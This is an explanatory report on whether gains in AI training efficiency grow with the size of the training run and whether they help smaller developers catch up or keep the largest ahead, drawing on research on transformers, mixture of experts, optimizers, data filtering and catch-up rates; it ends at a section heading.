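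## Do training-side gains grow with the size of the training run?

Some training-side gains grow with the size of the training run. Switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, seems to save a larger share of computation in larger runs, and so does using mixture of experts. Many smaller improvements save roughly the same share at any size, and filtering the training data seems to help less as runs grow. Most of the evidence comes from experiments far smaller than a frontier developer's runs, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size.

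### Constant and growing gains

A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the training computation needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 10^22 FLOP and the new one needs half as much, the gain is 2. Researchers usually measure performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C), while most estimates treat it as a single number. If the old method reaches a certain loss with C FLOP, the new one reaches the same loss with C ÷ f(C) FLOP. f(C) is constant for some techniques and rises or falls with C for others, which are called scale-dependent.

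*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts gives a gain of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. The table compares these gains with a constant gain of 2.

| | Actual budget | Worth with a constant gain of 2 | Worth with Davidson's invented gains |
|---|---|---|---|
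| Smaller developer | 10^20 FLOP | 2 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| Frontier developer | 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Ratio between them | 100,000 | 100,000 | about 364,000 |

The growing gain helps both developers but leaves the smaller one further behind.

Progress is also harder to measure when gains depend on scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. At the 2025 budget, the new methods might have given a gain of only 2.5 times, with the rest coming from the larger scale.

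### Where the gains of 2012–2023 came from

According to an earlier estimate, better methods cut the computation needed for pre-training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods accounted for that reduction.

They began with ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one part of the model with an older version and measured how much efficiency was lost.

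| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them afterward | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the update steps | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

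Reverting four of these choices together made training less efficient by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 expected from multiplying their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing one change at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

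They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. For each design, they trained models of several sizes and fitted a curve:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the loss above 1.9 for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore keeps growing with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the harder level of 4.4.

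A transformer with the four older choices had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that those changes give about the same gain at any scale, and that all the scale-invariant gains they measured total less than tenfold.

Another large gain came from a better way of dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to add parameters. In 2022, the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model showed that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. With 10^21 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model of 7.7 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives 1.8 billion parameters and 91 billion tokens.

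The two rules nearly agree for small runs and diverge for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives these gains from switching:

| Training computation | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.1 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3 |

These figures hold only if developers followed the 2020 rule, which is unclear for many models. Small labs gained little by switching rules because the old rule had wasted little of their compute.

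Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, they use logarithms to calculate each one's share. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, both scale-dependent, together account for 88% of the reconstructed gain.

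For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total training-side gain might be only about twentyfold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip performance, would bring in a decade. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with smaller budgets.

### How much the reconstruction can support

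The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight V100s, which are old data-center chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that an earlier version of the work extrapolated from LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP to scales as large as 10^23 FLOP. The trend could easily change between those scales.

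The total is very sensitive to the fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With another way of extending the curves, it ranged from 17 to more than two million. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML gives a total of 6,930, twice the later figure.

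The share of the gain that comes from the two scale-dependent changes is steadier. It is close to 90% in both versions, and it remains a majority in all the sensitivity tests. But "scale-invariant" is also only an approximation. Even the small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would nearly double the gain from the four newer choices between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap.

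The baseline matters most for today's developers, because they are unlikely to choose an LSTM when training a language model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on ever larger budgets. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the calculation assumes that mixture of experts always gives a gain of 2. So even if large developers gained far more from the transformer, the next technique may not favor them.

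Epoch AI suggests that better training data may instead explain much of the measured progress. It notes that models improved in the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by techniques that need bigger runs. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their account stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training.

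There is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale within the tested range, but the exact size of that advantage at frontier scale is close to a guess.

### Can techniques be sorted into two groups?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler scheme in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call a technique compute-independent if it helps about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in large runs. They wanted to know whether restrictions on chip sales could stop a country's AI progress, given that compute-independent techniques would still work on limited hardware.

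The paper used earlier publications to estimate gains, then tested five techniques on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The five included sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and FlashAttention, which does the full comparison but moves less data inside the chip. Another was multi-query attention (MQA), which shrinks the KV cache.

| Technique | Their label | Gain estimated from earlier work | Measured gain, 50 million | Measured gain, 110 million |
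|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| MQA | Dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

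A gain below 1 means the technique wasted computation. The two attention methods went from harmful to roughly neutral, and Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the gains depend on the amount of training compute.

MQA is meant to make inference more efficient, not to lower training loss, so the experiment didn't measure its intended benefit. Sanderson and colleagues cite the original 2019 test, in which MQA cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds on a translation model, while training took about as long as before. MQA therefore already gave a twelvefold speedup on a model that was small by current standards.

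They defend the label by arguing that MQA's savings matter more as models and conversations grow, and that its effect on training also improved with model size in their tests. The first point is true, but it is about inference, and a compute-equivalent gain in training doesn't measure inference savings. The second is based on only two model sizes, and by the reported figures MQA never becomes useful for training.

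The reported gains also conflict with the losses listed beside them. In the larger model, sparse attention had a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the baseline. Under the stated method, any technique with a lower loss than the baseline must have a gain of at least 1, yet the table gives sparse attention 0.96. MQA's figures conflict in the same way, but by a smaller margin. If the losses are correct, sparse attention went from harmful to clearly helpful, which would fit its label better than the published gain.

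The gain from the "independent" techniques also changed with scale, but it shrank. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model and 1.80 in the larger one. Whether FlashAttention counts as independent of scale also depends on whether one measures FLOP or training time. It saves almost no FLOP at either size, but it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes in the smaller model, a speedup of 1.28, and from 484 to 320 minutes in the larger one, a speedup of 1.51. Its benefit in training time therefore grew with scale.

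Sorting techniques into compute-dependent and compute-independent therefore hides important differences. As training runs get larger, the same technique can save a constant share of FLOP but a growing share of training time, and it can greatly reduce the cost of inference without affecting training loss. In Epoch AI's article on the work, one of Sanderson's co-authors concedes that the division is messier in practice and that compute dependence is a matter of degree.

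Smaller developers can also benefit from compute-dependent gains. Sanderson and colleagues' lower estimate for the transformer comes from the paper that introduced it, in which a training run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP matched or beat a rival model that had used 7.7 × 10^19, a saving of more than 95%. One H100 at full 16-bit speed could do the smaller run in about an hour.

### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat each layer's parameters as a grid and adjust them together. Researchers have tested these newer optimizers at several scales and reached conflicting conclusions.

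In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately. The best ones were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. Many earlier claims of a twofold gain came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied setup, correcting only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

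*Muon* (2025) finds nearly the opposite. Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW, and the savings were slightly greater in larger models. But the paper reuses AdamW's settings for Muon, adjusted by a scaling factor, instead of tuning Muon's from scratch, and Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimizers can need very different settings.

Differences in tuning are a likely reason for the disagreement, based on the results in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers adjusted the settings to each model's width and depth by rules they had derived, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, a related optimizer, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling, the advantage quickly vanished. They also point out that loss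 falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can look like a 40% difference in computation. A small tuning mistake can therefore make a constant gain appear to shrink.

The length of training also matters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) uses Wen and colleagues' setup to test a version of Muon that holds the overall size of certain parameter grids fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version kept a speedup of 20–30%, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and its speedup grew with longer training. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), the gains from Muon and SOAP were roughly constant across training lengths, at 1.3 to 1.7. Another optimizer, ADANA, started behind both but caught up with Muon in longer runs.

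So a gain can grow with the amount of training text even if it doesn't grow with the number of parameters. That could help a smaller developer, who may want to train a small model on a lot of text so that it is cheap to run.

A well-tuned optimizer probably gives a modest gain that changes little with model size, but developers differ in how they can tune it. Someone training a small model can try dozens of settings. A frontier developer can't repeat its largest run, so it has to rely on rules for scaling up settings from smaller runs. It can run many medium-sized experiments to find those rules, which smaller developers can use only if somebody publishes them.

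### Lower precision and cleaner data

Low-precision training does the arithmetic with fewer bits per number. Going from 16 bits to 8 on an H100 can at best halve the time the same operations take. This gain doesn't show up in a FLOP count, and neither does FlashAttention's. In principle the speedup is the same for a small lab and a large one, provided rounding errors don't do more damage in longer runs. Sanderson and colleagues list mixed-precision training, which combines several number formats, among the reasons for DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, but they don't measure how its effect changes with scale.

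Data selection may favor smaller runs. Developers usually filter web text heavily before training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this still helps when compute is plentiful in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

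The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low. Given enough compute, it gave the best results for models of about 330 million parameters or more. A 15-million-parameter model trained on it still lagged behind the same model trained on filtered text after 100 billion tokens. Larger models could apparently learn something from poor text without it harming what they learned from better text. Mohri and colleagues also added web pages with the words in random order. After about 11 billion tokens of training, most of these mixtures improved a 330-million-parameter model.

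A filter's gain is therefore above 1 in small runs and below 1 in very large ones. Mohri and colleagues predict, from experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, that the full collection of 240 trillion tokens could become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts current training runs at about 10^26 FLOP, which is 10,000 times less. Filtering is still worthwhile for everyone, and the prediction is another very long extrapolation. The experiments also tested how much a model can learn from a fixed stock of text, and a developer that can obtain or generate more good text has less reason to train on bad text.

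### Mixture of experts

The evidence that the gain grows is better for mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it and assumed a constant gain of 2 from earlier publications. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the gain over dense models rises steadily with compute and is larger when each token uses a smaller fraction of the experts.

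For a design in which each token uses about 3% of the experts, their fitted formula gives these gains:

| Training computation | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2.9 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 4.6 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.2 |

They fitted the formula mainly to runs of 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, then tested it well above that range, though with only one pair of models. The sparse model had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion per token, while the dense model had 6.1 billion. After both were trained on the same trillion tokens, the sparse model was slightly better, although its training had used less than a seventh of the computation.

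A comment on *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests why earlier studies found smaller gains. At equal compute, the best number of training tokens per active parameter is very different for sparse and dense models, so a comparison that doesn't use the best number for each will understate the gain. Forethought also considers a gain of 2 too low, and cites another study that estimated a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Even researchers who agree that the gain grows with the size of the training run disagree about how large it is.

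Using 7 instead of 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction would raise their total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and the share due to scale-dependent techniques from 88% to about 97%.

The formula also contradicts Sanderson and colleagues' suggestion that small sparse models may do worse than well-optimized dense ones. Tian and colleagues' figures imply that a sparse model gets almost three times as much from its compute as a dense one, even in a run of 10^18 FLOP. But this counts only arithmetic, and the sparse model in their test had nearly three times as many parameters as the dense one. A lab has to store and update all of those parameters during training, so one with few chips may run out of memory before it can use the gain.

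If memory is not a problem, a lab with 10^20 FLOP can train a model that would otherwise have required 4.6 times as much compute. For a developer with 100 times the lab's compute, the multiplier is 7.2, so its effective lead over the lab grows from 100-fold to about 160-fold.

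## Do training-side gains spread to smaller developers or keep the largest ahead?

Training-side gains spread to smaller developers and also keep the largest ahead. They make an existing level of performance cheap enough for smaller developers to reach, and let the largest developers reach a higher level on the same budget. How long smaller developers stay behind depends partly on whether they learn the new methods, and the delay matters more for some tasks than for others.

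### The same saving at two budgets

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, treats performance as a function of money spent. Hardware determines how many FLOP a dollar buys, and training methods determine how much performance those FLOP produce. An improvement in either lowers the cost of a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance a given budget can buy (the performance effect).

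Falling training costs can greatly widen access. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

In this invented example, a large developer spends $1 billion on each model and a small one spends $10 million. Training a model with some new capability would cost $3 billion with today's methods. Published techniques then triple what each training dollar buys every year.

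| Year | Cost of reaching the capability | Value of the large budget, in today's terms | Value of the small budget, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1 | $1 billion | $3 billion | $30 million |
| 3 | $111 million | $27 billion | $270 million |
| 5 | $12 million | $243 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 6 | $4 million | $729 billion | $7.3 billion |

The large developer reaches the capability after one year and the small one after about 5.2 years. By then, the large developer can train a model that would have cost $300 billion at the start. The delay between them follows from the two budgets and the yearly gain:

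delay = log(ratio of the budgets) ÷ log(yearly gain) = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Faster progress shortens the delay, but the large developer still has 100 times as much effective compute.

The example makes three assumptions that Pilz, Heim and Brown also make in their basic model and relax later in the paper: the developers' budgets stay constant, both developers receive every improvement, and each has only the models it trains itself.

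Pilz, Heim and Brown cite an estimate that the largest investors double their spending on training every two years. If only the large developer in the example did this, the small developer would take longer to match each new capability, and would need more than seven years to match one that the large developer first achieved in year 10.

Developers can also pay for access to a frontier model or download an open-weight one instead of training their own. A company that only wants a capability in its product may therefore get it years before it could afford to train a model with it.

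### Published and private methods

The assumption that both developers receive every improvement is also doubtful. A frontier developer can use anything that a university or a smaller company publishes and can keep its own discoveries private. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in its 2019 publication but included almost none of this in its 2023 report on GPT-4. They expect private methods to spread mainly when employees change jobs, somebody leaks them, or another team makes the same discovery.

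Secrecy has continued since then. The independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said this evidence could accelerate other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers, but he can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

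In the two-budget example, a private method that triples the large developer's efficiency puts the small developer one more year behind. A steady supply of private methods widens the gap further. If they improve the large developer's efficiency by an extra 50% a year, its effective lead grows from 100-fold to about 760-fold in five years.

Open-weight developers work against this by publishing their methods. DeepSeek's report on V3 is the best-known example, and NVIDIA's 2026 report on Nemotron 3 Ultra is a more recent one. V3's final training run, in 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier experiments. Frontier developers can read these reports too, so the methods in them don't necessarily narrow the gap.

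Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much a developer could gain from published work alone. They took an open model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

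One H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed could do a training run of that size in about seven hours, so even a student could use these gains. But Patel and Han tested models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, and their training runs were tiny by commercial standards. Their results don't show how much frontier developers gain from private data.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates how efficiently individual companies use their training compute. By its estimates, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient. Microsoft's high figure may reflect something other than better algorithms, such as training on text written by a stronger model. Developers of smaller models may also be more efficient, but the evidence for this isn't statistically significant.

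The differences in compute are much larger. Models at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. An advantage like DeepSeek's would make little difference to a gap that wide, but one like Microsoft's would make a noticeable difference.

### The case for convergence

The largest developers may gain less and less from their lead in compute, even if it remains huge. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that modest models will therefore approach the performance of the best ones.

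Their model compares two developers that each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One keeps spending $1,000 per model while the other, the leader, increases its budget 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. A standard scaling law turns effective compute, C, into loss:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Both developers therefore approach the same floor, 1.7. The formula gives these results:

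| Year | Leader's budget | Fixed-budget model's loss above 1.7 | Leader's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the leader's spending keeps growing. In year 10, the leader spends 336,000 times as much as its rival for an advantage of 0.088.

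The timing of the peak depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues note that the peak comes after about ten years under an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly.

The model also assumes that both developers receive all algorithmic progress and gain equally from it, which is doubtful for techniques that work better in larger runs. If the fixed-budget developer's algorithms improve only 1.9-fold a year, the rate implied by Patel and Han's results, the gap in year 10 is about 0.18 instead of 0.09. Secrecy delays convergence in this model but can't prevent it, because both developers still approach the same floor.

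Convergence is much faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of model a user can run on a fixed budget grows ninefold a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute to train. If the cost of inference falls tenfold, a user can therefore run a model trained with about 100 times as much compute on the same budget, provided someone else has trained it and made it available.

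Their evidence from real models fits this difference. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models at any price. The evidence on training budgets was inconclusive. Using parameter count as a rough substitute for training compute, they found that the gap between small models and the best models was either constant or growing.

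### When a small gap in loss matters

Even a loss gap as small as 0.088 can matter, because small errors add up when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, reconsider the convergence argument with this problem in mind. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are among the authors. They give a simplified formula for the chance of getting a whole answer right when every token has to be correct:

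accuracy = e^(−L × T)

L is the loss above the floor and T is the number of tokens. The next table applies this formula to the losses above.

| Year | 10 tokens, fixed budget | 10 tokens, leader | 100 tokens, fixed budget | 100 tokens, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 36% | 87% | under 0.01% | 24% |
| 15 | 70% | 98% | 3% | 83% |

Between years 10 and 15, the gap narrows on short answers but widens on long ones. It eventually closes on long ones too, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but by then the leader may have moved on to tasks that need 1,000 correct tokens. The formula treats errors as independent and assumes no mistake can be repaired. Mistakes in real tasks often do less damage, so the direction of the effect matters more than these percentages.

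Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure without one, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Performance on many useful measures grows faster than that.

They give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and cares how often it is correct. As cheaper models approach 100% accuracy, this engineer has less reason to pay for a better one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and keeps benefiting from larger models. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point, but it also means a tenth as many errors. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

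Direct competition can also make a small advantage valuable. Pilz, Heim and Brown mention algorithmic trading, where a slight edge in speed can decide who makes the profit, and lawsuits, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. A hospital that uses a model to summarize records has no opponent, so it may be satisfied with a model slightly worse than the best.

Another objection is that pre-training loss doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) compares the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

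| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so the Claude losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different scores, and GPT-4.5 scored below o3 despite its lower loss. Two developers could therefore converge in loss while one stayed well ahead in capability. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning and to training on synthetic data.

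Recent pre-training results also don't fit the convergence model, in which the leader's yearly improvement shrinks as it approaches the floor. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The acceleration doesn't disprove a floor, and OpenAI measured loss on its own code, but it suggests that better methods or data can outweigh diminishing returns for a while. According to 机器之心, general capability scores didn't speed up as much.

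### How fast do others catch up?

Estimates of how quickly it becomes cheaper to match an existing model differ widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then used three families of Llama models to estimate how capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

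Here b represents the quality of the methods. For the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

That figure is very sensitive to k. Using only Llama 2 gives a factor of about 4, while using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20. Their estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that the yearly gain is the same at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

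A disputed analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives a much faster rate. For each score on a combined benchmark, it identifies the model that reached that score with the least training compute, then tracks how quickly that minimum fell. The median decline across score levels is 16-fold a year, while a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. Declines at individual levels range from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, a strong reason to distrust the average.

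The two estimates differ partly because they include different models. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, since the compute for the final run doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. The faster estimate includes them because copying a stronger model is a normal way to catch up. This estimate is therefore more relevant to a smaller developer that can use a frontier model's outputs, and less relevant to how quickly the leader can advance.

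The faster estimate also counts reasoning models at their highest setting. These models may need less training compute to reach a given score, but they use more compute to answer each question. A critic added that later models are more likely to score well because they were trained for the tests or because their training data contained test questions. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result, but withdrew this objection after the analyst recalculated without them. The average fell to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

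These rates would have very different consequences for two developers whose budgets differ by a factor of 100:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay before the smaller developer matches a given model |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

A rate of around 6 to 16 seems a reasonable guess for smaller developers that can learn from released models. Ho and colleagues also tried the more direct method in an appendix and got a median of about 10, but they considered it unreliable.

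These estimates all measure progress toward models with public scores, but frontier developers also have unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a pre-training loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later. By November, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.225 and a capability score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A smaller developer that matched the best public model would still be behind, and it couldn't distill the unreleased models because it would have no access to them.

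### Frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. These models included some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, which has made training compute a poor guide to what a model can do.

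In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the limit includes reinforcement learning, and worried that developers could build dangerous models without using enough compute for anyone to notice. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more. Nesov added that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

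Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, about 25 times the chip time of DeepSeek-V3's final run. At $2.74 an hour, that would cost roughly $190 million. A university couldn't pay for this, but a well-funded smaller company might. If the compute needed to match the model then fell sixfold a year, matching it would cost about $5 million after two years.

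A smaller developer that rents more chips would still need to know how to use them as well as Anthropic does. The more Anthropic's lead comes from algorithms, the less extra chips alone would help the developer catch up. It would have to discover the methods itself, hire people who know them, or learn from a rival that publishes something similar. McCandlish expects AI to take on more algorithm research and speed up progress further, even if training runs don't grow much. This could widen the gap if the companies with the best models also make the most discoveries and keep them private.

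The cost of a final training run also excludes much of what a developer needs to produce it. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article, Anthropic could remain at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run, but compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A smaller company with $190 million could afford one run of that size but would have no money left for the experiments it needs to decide what to train.

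## Can cheaper inference advance the frontier without a new model?

Cheaper inference can advance the frontier if "frontier" means the best result someone can get for a given price or in a given time, because many tasks go better when the model writes more before answering. It doesn't expand what the model can do with the same number of tokens.

### The case that only training counts

Some techniques, such as speculative decoding, speed up decoding without changing the output distribution. If a model had a 3% chance of writing a correct proof before the speedup, it has the same chance afterward, and if it had no chance, it still has none. This is because the model's parameters determine the probability of every possible answer, and the speedup doesn't change them.

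A rich buyer could have bought the extra tokens at the old price, so the speedup only makes the same result cheaper. By this argument, only training can make a model produce answers that were previously impossible for it, because training changes the parameters.

The point about probabilities is correct. The point about rich buyers depends on what "frontier" means.

### Three meanings of "frontier"

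METR (2026) describes an AI agent's ability as a curve of its score against the resources it uses. Those resources can be measured in tokens, money or time, and the choice determines whether cheaper inference changes the curve.

The *fixed-token frontier* is what the best model can do with a given number of tokens. A lossless speedup does not change it.

The *fixed-budget frontier* is the best result anyone can get for a given cost or in a given time. If tokens become r times cheaper, a budget of x dollars buys what r × x dollars bought before:

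new score at x = old score at r × x

Where the curve is flat, this changes nothing. Where it is still rising, the same budget now gets a higher score.

The *next-model frontier* is what the next model will be able to do. Cheaper inference can affect it because developers use a model's output to train later models, and because the cost of serving a model influences how large they make it.

The argument that only training matters is therefore fully right only for the fixed-token frontier. But METR also points out that new models tend to reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price, rather than simply doing the old work more cheaply. Cheaper tokens let a buyer get higher scores from an existing model, but training can raise the maximum score a model can reach.

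### Ways to spend more on an answer

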